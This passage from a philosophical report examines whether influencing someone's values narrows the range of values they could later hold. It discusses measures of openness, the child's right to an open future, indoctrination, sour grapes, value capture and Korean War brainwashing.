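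The objection is right that a value can be fixed and still be one's own. Reath (1998) allows in *Normative dimensions of autonomy* that an autonomous person may find certain commitments inescapable because they are part of who that person is. The usual example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told the Diet of Worms, "Here I stand; I can do no other." People still regard the convictions he felt unable to abandon as his own.

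Weimer imagines a version of the story in which, on the evening before his appearance, Luther receives reliable evidence that the Bible passages behind his reforms are not authentic and were inserted by a rebellious translator a generation earlier. If Luther couldn't take in the evidence, or took it in but still couldn't adjust his views, we would begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions. The historical Luther seems to have been more open to changing his mind, since he reportedly began by saying that he would not retract anything unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him.

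## What it means to leave the range of future values open

Luther's convictions could be his own and still leave little room for others. By the time he spoke at Worms, he was very unlikely to end his life as a contented friar, and the books and teachers that had shaped him were partly responsible. It is tempting to conclude that all influence on values works like this. The argument has three premises:

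1. Steering a person's values makes some values more likely than they would otherwise have been.
2. When some values become more likely, others become less likely.
3. Making a value less likely restricts the range of values the person could come to hold.

It follows that steering a person's values always narrows the range of values they could later hold. If so, no steering leaves that range open, and a good school differs from a cult only in how much it narrows the range for its pupils.

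The opening premise repeats the definition of steering. The claim that other values become less likely follows arithmetically if the values are rivals. If Tonya must end up putting exactly one thing first, the chances of all the candidates add up to 1, so making family more likely makes something else less likely. But many values aren't rivals. She can learn to love music without caring any less about her nieces. A defender of the argument can reply that "family and music" has then become more likely and "family without music" less likely. That is arithmetically correct, but it is odd to call the lost chance of never caring about music a restriction.

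The last premise is the doubtful one, because "restricts" could mean several things. If it means removing a value from the range, the premise is false, because a value whose chance falls from one in ten to one in twenty is still possible. If it means lowering the chance of any value, the premise is true by definition, but then raising the chance of a value should count as widening the range. All steering would then both widen and narrow the range, so the conclusion would no longer be an objection to steering. If it means making the range as a whole smaller, we can't tell whether the premise is true until we have a way to measure a range.

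### Counting values

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. Tonya's niece Rosa is fifteen. At thirty she will put one of four things first: family, faith, art or science. The chances are now 0.7 for family and 0.1 for each of the others. Tonya then starts taking her to galleries, lends her biographies of scientists and brings her along to several churches. The chances become 0.4 for family and 0.2 for each of the others. Rosa's classmate Leo starts with an equal chance of each value. He then joins a religious youth group that takes up all his free time, and his chances become 0.97 for faith and 0.01 for each of the others.

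The simplest measure is the number of values a person could still reach. Economists have studied a similar measure for sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions:

- Two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
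- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three has to rank sets by the number of options they contain. For example, a choice between A and B must tie with a choice between C and D. A alone ties with C alone, so adding B to each makes {A, B} tie with {B, C}. B alone also ties with D alone, so adding C to each makes {B, C} tie with {C, D}. Therefore {A, B} ties with {C, D}. The same reasoning shows that larger sets of equal size tie, and that a set with one more option ranks higher.

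Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result naive. The standard objection is that it ignores how different the options are. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, compare a traveller who can reach a city only in a blue car with one who can go only by train. The two may be equally free. But if we also offer each of them a red car, the train traveller gains a real choice, while the other can only choose the car's colour. If we only count options, a child who could become a Methodist or a Baptist has as open a future as one who could become a Methodist or an atheist.

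Bervoets and Gravel examine a rule that ranks sets only by how much their two most dissimilar members differ. They admit that the rule is extreme, because on plausible assumptions it counts a choice between walking and taking the train as just as diverse as one that also includes a bicycle and a car. If Rosa could become only a nun or a physicist, her range under this rule would be as wide as if every life in between were also open to her.

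Amartya Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example of wanting to go home from the office on foot. Sen says it would be absurd to claim that he has as much effective freedom if he is only allowed to hop home on one leg as if he is only allowed to walk normally.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed that an added option increases freedom only if some reasonable person in that position would like it best. This conflicts with the assumption that having only one option gives the same amount of freedom whatever the option is. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then someone who can only hop gains freedom if walking is added, but someone who can only walk gains none if hopping is added. Having both options therefore gives more freedom than only hopping and the same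 freedom as only walking, so only hopping and only walking can't give equal freedom. We could drop the assumption, but then we would have to judge the options before we could measure anyone's freedom. This is harder for values than for ways of getting home, because what reasonable people prefer depends on the values they already hold.

Counting also misses what has happened to Leo, who could reach four values before he joined the youth group and can still reach four. If we ignored any value with less than, say, a 5% chance, a tiny change at the threshold would count as a large loss, and a large change above it might not count at all.

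### Spreading the chances

Entropy, a measure from information theory, takes the probabilities into account. For values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = Σ pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ)

The result is in bits, and ranges from 0 when one value is certain to a maximum when all the values are equally likely, which is 2 bits for four values. Rosa starts at 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322), or 1.36 bits, and rises to 1.92 after Tonya's outings. Leo falls from 2 bits to 0.24. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally likely values, which rises from about 2.6 to 3.8 for Rosa and falls from 4 to about 1.2 for Leo.

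By this measure, the last premise of the argument is false, because Tonya widened Rosa's range by making it less likely that Rosa will put family first. The measure also shows that a range can shrink a great deal without any foreclosure, since Leo could still become an artist.

Entropy measures only how spread out Rosa's chances are, so it can miss very strong steering. If somebody moved her from a 0.7 chance of family to a 0.7 chance of faith, with every other value at 0.1 in both cases, her entropy would stay at 1.36.

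Like counting, entropy doesn't measure how different the possibilities are from each other. Biologists use it to measure species diversity, and Bervoets and Gravel object that a world divided equally between two species of fly would score the same as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. They also point out that entropy can fall when nothing disappears, for example when one species multiplies until the others are a tiny share of the total. This breaks a principle they find natural, that adding something to a set never makes it less diverse, but they grant that a plausible "relativist" idea of diversity could accept the result. For a person's future values, entropy's ability to fall when nothing disappears seems to be an advantage, because this is roughly what happened to Leo.

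The result also depends on how we divide up the values, which is a more awkward problem. Suppose we split "family" into four equally likely values: raising children, looking after one's parents, keeping a marriage strong and carrying on a family farm. Rosa's chances change exactly as before, but her entropy now falls from 2.76 bits to 2.72. So anyone who reports that an influence widened a person's range has already decided which differences between values matter.

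### The worth of flexibility

Another approach asks how much it is worth to a person to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose among sets of options and will pick one option from the set later. Someone might prefer a restaurant that serves both salad and steak to one that serves only salad and to one that serves only steak. Kreps showed that people with such preferences, under certain conditions, choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. One way to write the value of a set A is

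V(A) = Σ p(s) × max U(a, s)

Here s runs over the tastes the person might have, p(s) is the chance of each, and the maximum is the value of the best option in A for someone with that taste.

Suppose a way of life is worth 10 to Rosa if it suits what she puts first and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, having only family life available is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her. Having all four ways of life available is worth 10, because she can choose whichever suits her. So the other three add 3. After Tonya's outings they add 6, because Rosa is less likely to want a family life. For Leo, the added worth falls from 7.5 to 0.3.

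| Chances of the four values | Values within reach | Entropy in bits | Added worth of the other three ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa before: 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 1.36 | 3 |
| Rosa after: 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 1.92 | 6 |
| Leo before: 0.25 each | 4 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Leo after: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.3 |

The last column shows that Leo has less use for the alternatives after he joins the youth group. It doesn't show that he has lost anything, since he scores 10 both before and after when all four ways of life are available. A community could even offer its members a single way of life and they would all score 10, if it first made sure that they would want no other. Kreps's approach takes a person's possible tastes as given and evaluates options by how well they serve those tastes. This gives a good reason to protect options for someone whose values are uncertain,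 but no reason to object when somebody else removes the uncertainty.

People may also fail to foresee their future tastes. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) compares the options people choose to keep available with what they later pick, and identifies the conditions under which someone has completely overlooked a future taste. Daniel, who slept through parts of his first jazz concert, would probably have paid very little the week before to keep the option of hearing jazz. If we had valued that option by his own choices, we would have greatly undervalued it.

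### Being able to turn back

These measures describe a person's future values as seen from the present. Revisability is how likely a person is to change a value once they have it. Suppose Leo and Mara, another member of his youth group, both put faith first at thirty. Each year Leo has a 5% chance of reconsidering and putting something else first, while Mara has a 0.1% chance. Over twenty years, Leo has a 64% chance of changing at least once and Mara has a 2% chance, even though they put the same value first at thirty.

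Leo's chance might be higher because he has friends outside the group, or because he once watched his parents change their minds about something important. Mara's might be lower because she depends on the group for her job and her flat, or because she is unable to give up the value at all, as a devoted father can't stop caring about his children. The chance of changing is only a rough guide, because someone may examine a value carefully every year and keep it each time, while someone else may drop it on a whim.

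Changing one's values very often isn't desirable either. A doctor who gave up honesty whenever a patient's relative made a clever argument against it would hardly have values.

Revisability gives a further reason to reject the claim that all steering narrows the range of a person's future values. If Tonya teaches Rosa how to find the weak point in an argument, Rosa may become more likely to value science and also better able to give up that value later. The argument for the claim shows only that anyone who steers a person's values makes some values more likely than others. Steering is therefore never neutral, but it can still leave a person with a wider range than before.

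### The child's right to an open future

Philosophers have argued about openness mostly in connection with children. In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg proposed that every child has a "right to an open future". As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg thought that adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, while others, such as the right to practise a religion freely, belong only to autonomous adults. But other people can violate an adult right before the child is old enough to use it. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, yet cutting off the baby's legs would violate in advance the right to do so. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", and together they make up the right to an open future.

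His main test case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three Amish families took their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade, and a court fined the parents $5 each. The parents believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation, and wanted them to learn farming and housekeeping by doing them within the community.

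In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court sided with the parents. It thought that one or two more years of school would make little difference to the children, who would grow up able to support themselves anyway, and that enforcing the law could threaten the survival of Amish communities. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, stressing that children have constitutional interests of their own (Foster, 2009). A child might want to become "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote, and would have to break with Amish tradition to do it.

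Feinberg wrote that education should give a child "as many open opportunities as possible", yet he sympathised with Justice Byron White rather than Douglas. White had joined the majority because the two missing years seemed minor. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, considers Feinberg's position inconsistent. He asks how many teenagers who leave school after the eighth grade ever return for the later grades, which they would normally need for college. If very few do, two missing years can close off most professions. Bandman would replace Feinberg's right with a right to develop, which includes care, nurture and enlightenment as well as freedom.

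The Court's opinion raises a problem for both Douglas and Bandman. An expert testified that a high school cannot pass on Amish values. Adolescence is when Amish children must learn to enjoy physical labour and grow into the faith, and the Court accepted that high school puts a serious barrier between them and the community. More schooling would therefore have made it easier for Barbara Miller, one of the fifteen-year-olds, to become an oceanographer and harder for her to become a contented Amish farmer.

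*Genetic modification and genetic determinism* describes a similar dispute about deaf parents who want a deaf child, and reports Dena Davis's objection that such parents violate the child's right to an open future because the child won't be able to take a full part in hearing culture. One could plausibly reply that a hearing child may never belong to Deaf culture in the way that the parents do. But hearing children of deaf parents often learn to sign, while a deaf child can't choose to hear. So although there are losses on both sides, they need not be equal.

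### Whether openness can be neutral

Suppose a state wants to give every child the largest possible set of options without taking sides on how people should live. American society as a whole offers far more ways of life than an Amish community does. But a person brought up outside that community can't just add Amish life to their options. Even if they bought a farm and a buggy, they would have missed the upbringing that makes many Amish people want that life. If the state had Amish children brought up in the wider society, it would be replacing their options with a larger set that doesn't contain all the original ones.

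The state could argue that the larger set is better by counting the options, despite the problems with counting, or by claiming that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well. The second argument is a form of perfectionism, the view that a state may promote a particular idea of the good life. Many liberals reject perfectionism because citizens disagree so deeply about what a good life is. Someone who wants to remain neutral might therefore conclude that the state should mostly leave religious parents alone. In *The Case for Restricted Perfectionism in Upbringing*, Chris Mills (2023) takes the middle position that parents may raise children according to their own idea of the good life, while the state should stay out of questions about what a good life is.

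But a state that leaves parents alone has let the parents decide, so its policy isn't neutral in its effects either. It may be better to compare upbringings by how easily a person could later change her way of life than by the number of options. We could ask how hard the change would be for Barbara after each upbringing if, at twenty-five, she wanted the other life. As an Amish woman with eight years of schooling, she would have to make up the lost years and perhaps leave everyone she knew. As a high-school graduate, she would have to learn farm work and persuade a small community to accept her. These difficulties differ in kind, but we can investigate them. The Amish also baptise people only in late adolescence, when they are old enough to take on the obligations voluntarily, so they have one formal occasion to decide. The value of that occasion depends on whether someone who has never lived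 any other way can seriously imagine declining.

### Why nobody can keep everything open

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Claudia Mills challenged the idea that parents should keep a child's future as open as possible. One difficulty is that childhood is short. If Rosa practises the violin for four hours a day, she may become a concert violinist, but she probably won't become a gymnast or learn Mandarin. If she tries a bit of everything, she keeps more options at a modest level but loses those that need an early start. Each childhood keeps some options that the other loses, and her parents can't avoid this choice by standing back, because then her school and friends will fill the time.

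Lotz (2006) replied to Mills in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*. In a passage that Millum quotes, she says that parents should help to provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and develop the child's capacity for critical reflection and independent deliberation. This is much more plausible than asking parents to maximise something, but somebody has to decide which options are valuable and how many make a range.

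Millum's main criticism of the debate is that Feinberg's argument can't settle what a child's right to an open future protects. Millum distinguishes three versions of the right. A strong version protects every option that the future adult might permissibly choose, a moderate version protects a reasonable selection of options, and a weak version protects only the child's developing capacity to make choices.

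The strong version has absurd results. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people it baptised as babies. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home for free, and Graeme refuses. His daughter can never join, but hardly anyone would say he has violated her rights. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She too has removed some of her child's options without obviously wronging him.

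The moderate version avoids these results, but Feinberg's reasoning doesn't lead to it. His comparison with cutting off a baby's legs is misleading, because that would violate the baby's present right to bodily integrity. It would also destroy the capacity to walk, not just the chance to take particular walks. Millum also argues that respect for the future adult's choices doesn't require us to protect those choices now. If someone lends you a pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. A defender of Feinberg could answer that the pen's owner can already decide and the baby can't, so somebody must look after the baby's interests in the meantime. Millum would agree that those interests matter. In *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025), he argues that the legitimate claims people make by appealing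 to such a right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights, and that talk of a special right obscures them.

Millum's remarks on preferences matter most for a theory of future values. He holds that adults have no right that others leave their preferences, which include both desires and values, alone. If a friend explains the evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer, and you go off whisky, the friend hasn't violated your rights. Hypnotising you into disliking whisky without your consent would be wrong because of the method, not the resulting dislike. Since rights-in-trust are adult rights that others can violate in advance, parents don't violate them merely by shaping what a child will come to value. Feinberg's right therefore protects options and capacities, and a child could have all of these and still grow up wanting only one kind of life.

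One might object that the same influence affects a child more, because a four-year-old has almost no opinions to weigh against what her parents tell her, whereas you already had some to weigh against your friend's evidence. Millum's view is compatible with this. He says that parents who brainwash a child until she can't think for herself wrong her by damaging her capacity for autonomy, and he doesn't rule out other moral limits on how parents shape values.

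Millum thinks the weak version of the right is too widely accepted to resolve any serious dispute. I expect it could resolve some, because critical reflection on one's values may require experience of other people's values. He cites a critique of *Yoder* by Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro, who argue that children have a claim to an education that makes them capable of such reflection. If Barbara Miller needed high school to become capable of it, even the weak version could have supported a different decision in her case.

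Most people wouldn't want parents to leave their children's values entirely open. As Millum points out, parents who declined to teach a child that cruelty is wrong, so as not to prejudice the matter, would be failing at their job. Feinberg wrote that an ideally neutral state would let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on the child, which, taken literally, comes close to recommending maximum entropy. But he also said that parents should pass on their own values by example and instruction, so he presumably didn't want all of a child's possible values to be equally likely.

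### Reflection with more than one end point

Adults, unlike small children, can reflect on what others tell them, so an honest adviser who only helps them reflect might not be selecting their values for them. On a popular view in metaethics, a person should value what they would value if they had full information, had thought everything through and had resolved any inconsistencies. If Tonya's reflection would always lead her to the same values, an adviser who gives her accurate information can only help her reach them sooner.

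But she might reach different conclusions on reflection depending on the order in which she encounters things. Suppose she plans to read two truthful memoirs, one by a woman who emigrated at thirty and never regretted it, and the other by a woman who came home to look after her father. If she reads the emigrant's book first, the daughter seems timid to her, but if she starts with the daughter's book, the emigrant seems lonely. The first book changes the standard by which she judges the second, and either way she remains satisfied with her conclusion however long she thinks about it.

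A simple model from probability theory, Pólya's urn, behaves in this way. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first ball is red, the expected final proportion rises from a half to two thirds. If the urn already contains fifty balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected proportion by only about half a percentage point. Reflection may be similar if each argument a person accepts makes related arguments more convincing, and honest influence would then have the most effect when it comes early.

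Irving could therefore steer Tonya by lending her the daughter's memoir first. Suppose this raises her chance of deciding that she belongs near her family from 50% to 80%. The entropy over her two possible conclusions then falls from 1 bit to 0.72, though everything she has read is true. Some accounts would call Irving manipulative if he chose the order for this purpose and kept quiet about it, but it would be hard to call him that if he just lent her the book he had finished that morning, even though the effect on her would be the same.

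Saying that the right conclusion is the one Tonya's idealised self would reach doesn't help much, because there are many ways to idealise her. If she chooses one by her present values, those values decide the result, and if her idealised self chooses, we first need to know which idealised self to ask. If idealising her means giving her all the information in the world, her idealised self would need a mind very unlike hers to hold it. That self might care about things she couldn't understand, and she would have to decide whether to trust it.

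If Irving had said nothing, Tonya would have read whichever book the library had in stock, so the result still wouldn't have depended on reflection alone. He could give her both books at once and mention that the order seems to matter, which would reduce his influence over the result and help her notice it.

Reflection also narrows a person's range whenever it reaches a conclusion. Before Tonya made up her mind, she might have gone either way, and afterwards one outlook is much more likely than the other. *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* (1999) presents a formal model in which a person's set of possible tastes can shrink over time but never grow. We would expect roughly this of people who could foresee every taste they might have and gradually found out which ones were theirs. Daniel's discovery of jazz suggests that real people sometimes gain possibilities too.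 If narrowing were always a loss, people would lose something whenever they settled what they care about. Once someone has settled this, it is more useful to ask whether they could still reconsider.

### Where manipulation and narrowing come apart

As Irving's nagging and the closed religious community showed, manipulation and narrowing can occur separately. The table gives an example of each combination.

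| | Narrows the range of future values | Doesn't narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | Irving makes Tonya feel guilty for a year, until any wish for a partner seems disloyal to her. | A car dealer plays on a buyer's pride to sell him a more expensive car. |
| **Not manipulative** | An honest argument convinces a young man that slavery is wrong. | Tonya takes Rosa to galleries and several churches. |

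The dealer's customer can fairly complain that the dealer got him to spend money for a poor reason. But a week later the customer cares about the same things as before, and he could still come to care about almost anything.

The argument against slavery has the opposite effect. Suppose the young man stands to inherit a plantation, and the argument reduces his chance of growing into someone who takes pride in being a master from fair to almost none. If that outcome had been more likely than any of the others, the entropy of his future values might rise for a while as the others became more likely. But if abolition was already his most likely cause and the argument makes it nearly certain, his range becomes narrower by any measure based on how the chances are spread, and nobody should want to restore it.

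If we applied Jones and Sugden's test for options to values, this wouldn't count as narrowing, because no reasonable person would value owning other people. The test gives the right answer here only because we have already judged slavery to be wrong. A planter in 1750 who applied it would have included slave-owning among the values of reasonable people, and might have excluded abolitionism as unreasonable.

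It may be better to admit that the argument narrows the young man's range and to ask how it has affected his ability to reconsider. He knows which premises persuaded him, including that enslaved people suffer and have plans of their own, and he can check them. If a drug had instead made him nauseous whenever he thought about slavery, he might have reached the same opinion, but he would have no premises to check.

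## How values narrow while every option stays available

If the young man had taken the drug, he would still inherit the plantation, and could still read what he liked and talk to anyone. He would have kept all his options, but some values would now be out of his reach. People's values can also narrow in this way without a drug, for example through ordinary teaching or a number on a wristband.

### Indoctrination

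Leo's religious youth group may have taught him well or indoctrinated him. Philosophers of education disagree about what distinguishes indoctrination from good teaching. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, groups their theories by whether the deciding factor is what the teacher teaches, how the teacher teaches it, or the result.

Content is a poor test of indoctrination. If teaching an ideology is always indoctrination, then so is a lesson on why democracy is just. A test that counted only false or unjustified ideologies would be hard to apply, because people who disagree about religion and politics also disagree about which ones those are.

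According to theories of method, indoctrinators get pupils to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it, for example by punishing questions. But Leo's group leader could welcome questions and teach Leo the standard arguments for God's existence, along with an answer to every familiar objection, until he could win most debates. Many people would still call that indoctrination. These theories also seem too broad, because children have to accept some principles of reasoning before they can evaluate anything.

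I. A. Snook defended another theory, which focuses on what the teacher intends. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, criticises this focus, and Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that an indoctrinator need not intend to indoctrinate. A leader who grew up in the group may sincerely think he is showing Leo the evidence and still close Leo's mind. Casement also argues that the debate has neglected the learner's experience.

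Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, discusses Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena's account, which defines indoctrination by its result, a closed mind. On their account, a person is closed-minded about a belief if they are too emotionally attached to its being true to give due weight to reasons against it. The belief has become part of who they are and why their life matters.

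This could happen to Leo gradually. The group gives him his friends, then responsibility for the younger children, and then a reason to be proud of himself. By then, a good argument against his faith threatens all three, so although he can still borrow any book he wants from the library, he reads critics of religion only to find their mistakes.

Siegel thinks the basic fault is holding a belief without regard to the evidence, whatever the cause. A lazy or gullible pupil can have this fault without emotional attachment. Siegel's may be the better account of bad thinking, but the attachment matters for the range of a person's future values. A gullible pupil may change his mind as soon as he meets another confident speaker, but Leo probably won't. Siegel agrees with Callan and Arena that closed-mindedness is a matter of degree and that people can recover from it.

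Some closed minds seem harmless, though. Ranalli, who defends an outcome theory, gives the example of pupils who learn that the Earth is round and dismiss the alternatives without hearing the case for them, and suggests that this may be innocuous indoctrination. One could also say that most of these pupils aren't closed-minded in Callan and Arena's sense, because they have no emotional stake in the shape of the Earth and would presumably change their minds if they saw good evidence.

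In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any definition of indoctrination can work, because each one also covers things no upbringing can avoid. It is hard to say how a seven-year-old could be suitably open-minded about the flag on the classroom wall, and a teacher who leaves the walls bare also shapes the child. Pavel adds that closed-minded devotion to personal liberty arouses less suspicion than closed-minded devotion to a religion. People who apply the outcome test may therefore be relying on their own views about which values are good.

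She is right that the test is of little use with a seven-year-old, but it becomes more useful later. When Leo is twenty-five, we can ask whether he can take an objection to his faith seriously, and ask the same about a liberal his age.

If indoctrination is defined by its result, it doesn't need a manipulator, only teachers and friends who make a belief unpleasant to doubt. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College course notes, Callan and Arena say the wrong lies in exploiting the teacher's power over the learner, and a sincere teacher could presumably do that without realising it. Leo would have trouble noticing what had happened to him, because refusing to consider an objection probably feels to him like loyalty or common sense. His best clue might be that certain questions make him angry.

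### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, can't reach them, and says they are too green and fit only for louts. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that changes, without the person noticing, because they think they can't have something. Elster was raising a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

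The fox stops wanting the grapes after he finds he can't reach them, and he may still not want them if they come back within reach. Suppose the firm abroad withdraws its job offer to Tonya. Over the winter she comes to think that people who emigrate are rootless and a bit selfish. In spring the firm offers her the job again on the same terms, and she no longer wants it. She has the same options as a year ago but thinks fewer of them are worth taking.

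Not all adjustment to circumstances is like this. A runner whose knees give out may decide to learn to love swimming. Elster called this character planning and thought it was good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way. The difference from sour grapes is hard to state, because the runner and the fox both end up wanting only what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of the difference in Elster's work and thinks none succeeds.

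One proposed difference between sour grapes and the runner's change of tastes is that sour grapes is purely causal, but the runner's new tastes have causes too. Another is that sour grapes is unconscious, but so is becoming hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. The third is that a planner's desires about his own desires shape what he comes to want, as when the runner wants to want to swim. Colburn objects to this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to want only obedient desires, and so suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. Her wish to be obedient could itself be sour grapes, if she formed it because her society offered independent women so little.

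Colburn answers that the explanation for an adaptive preference must stay hidden from the person, because it would stop explaining the preference if the person knew it. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour. But the runner can acknowledge that he swims because of his bad knees and enjoy swimming just as much.

If Colburn is right, noticing an adaptive preference is enough to end it, or at least to change the person's reason for it. Suppose Tonya realises that her low opinion of emigrants dates from the week the firm turned her down. She will then have to find another reason for it, good or bad, or give it up. Sour grapes is therefore probably easier to undo than indoctrination, but she needs some reason to examine how her opinion formed.

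In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. As Colburn describes this view, the fox changes his mind about these grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good. Tonya might similarly notice that she still admires a cousin who emigrated. Colburn thinks this account misses some kinds of adaptive preference, but such an inconsistency could still be a useful warning.

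The fox's values can change without a manipulator, but a manipulator could use the same process because it depends on what the person believes is available. If Irving convinced Tonya that the firm would never ask her again, she might stop wanting to be asked without any further influence from him.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the daily step goals on their Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

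What Nguyen calls value capture begins with a person whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. An institution or a device presents them with a simple version of those values, usually a number. The person adopts it without adapting it, and then "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether they feel any healthier has not undergone value capture, because they are still judging the number by what they care about.

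Suppose Rosa goes to university because she is curious about nearly everything. Her grade average each term is the clearest sign she has of how well she is doing, and her parents and any future employer can understand it at once. She begins to choose courses where she expects a high mark. Before long she knows a lot about how each lecturer grades, but pays little attention to which lectures she is still thinking about the next day. She could still take a drawing class, but she doesn't look at that page of the catalogue.

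In *Value Collapse*, Nguyen explains why someone whose values have narrowed may not find out that something has gone wrong. People's values direct what they look at and how closely. A very clear value also sets firm limits on what matters, and people become less willing to look beyond those limits.

Nora Ammann, who proposed the test with the jazz lovers, argues that hardly anyone can state everything they care about correctly at the first attempt, so people depend on noticing what they left out and revising. Rosa's grade average leaves out her curiosity, but she doesn't notice the omission because she has stopped paying attention to her curiosity. The mistake goes uncorrected, and over the years she may come to care about little except her average.

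Asking herself what she values might not help a person notice that her values have narrowed. Nguyen thinks many people still describe their values as they did before but use a metric to apply them. For example, an academic may sincerely say she cares about truth but judge each of her papers by its citations.

Feelings may be a better guide. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to climb harder and harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He enjoyed it much more once he began to look for elegant movements instead. He was slower to notice the same problem in his work. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about philosophy's rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. After ten years he was so bored by what he was writing that he nearly left the profession. He then ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity. His escape suggests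 that value collapse is often incomplete, because people can still get bored when they judge their work only by a metric. However, it took Nguyen ten years to change course.

Value capture can happen without a manipulator. Many people buy a Fitbit because they hope it will change what motivates them. Institutions also have innocent reasons for preferring crude measures. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was the amount that would support an average family. A king who wanted to reward his soldiers fairly would have done better to give each a hide than ten acres. But only people who knew the local soil and weather could say how big a hide was, and a distant official needs a unit like the acre, which is the same everywhere.

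The best-known evidence comes from a study of American law schools by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking them, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions, such as academic research or helping poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants wanted the "best" school according to the rankings, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions.

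Some of this may not be value capture, as Nguyen acknowledges. A dean who loses donors when the school falls in the rankings may only be responding to incentives, and so may an applicant whose future employer reads them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a cleaner example. Its makers attached no rewards to it and warned that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments worked hard to rise in it anyway. (A minister might still have wanted the good headlines.)

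Explicit measures also do a lot of good. A grade average lets students move between universities and employers compare applicants from colleges they know nothing about. People who want to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate a country need a target that everyone understands the same way. Nguyen accepts this, and compares values to laws, some of which are best set for a whole country and others town by town. Sharing a precise target makes sense for emissions, but much less sense for fitness or music.

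Agreeing on a measure has drawbacks even when nobody imposes it. In a slightly fictionalised example from Nguyen's university, the humanities departments campaigned together for 5% more posts and a more racially diverse faculty. He would have liked them to push for creative work too, but they had no way to track creativity from year to year.

Another benefit of measures, which doesn't depend on coordination, is that they can reveal mistakes as well as hide them. Until somebody tests a school's poorest pupils, teachers who think the school is good may not realise that those pupils can't read. Whether a measure helps depends largely on whether anyone keeps looking at what it leaves out.

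### Brainwashing in Korea

A technique that could reliably replace a person's values would be far more powerful than any of this, and in the 1950s many Americans believed that the Chinese had one. The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English from the Chinese *hsi nao*, and people used it to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War had cooperated with their captors. Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, is sceptical in *Brainwashing* about the idea of an irresistible scientific weapon and prefers the term "coercive persuasion".

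The methods he describes were mainly social. In China, study groups of ten to twelve people met in villages, schools and jails. Each member wrote an autobiography, and the others searched it for reactionary tendencies. The organisers expected members to raise doubts about the official view, and when someone did, the others had to defend that view until the whole group agreed. In the prison camps, Global Dashboard recounts, the captors started with small concessions. A prisoner might admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and later share the list in a discussion group or on the radio.

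The results were much weaker than the word "brainwashing" suggests. *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), by the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, counted 7,190 captured Americans, of whom 4,428 survived. Investigators found grounds to charge at most 192 of the survivors, or one in 23, with serious offences against their comrades or their country. The website Korean War Educator lists 21 prisoners who refused to go home, or about one in 200 survivors.

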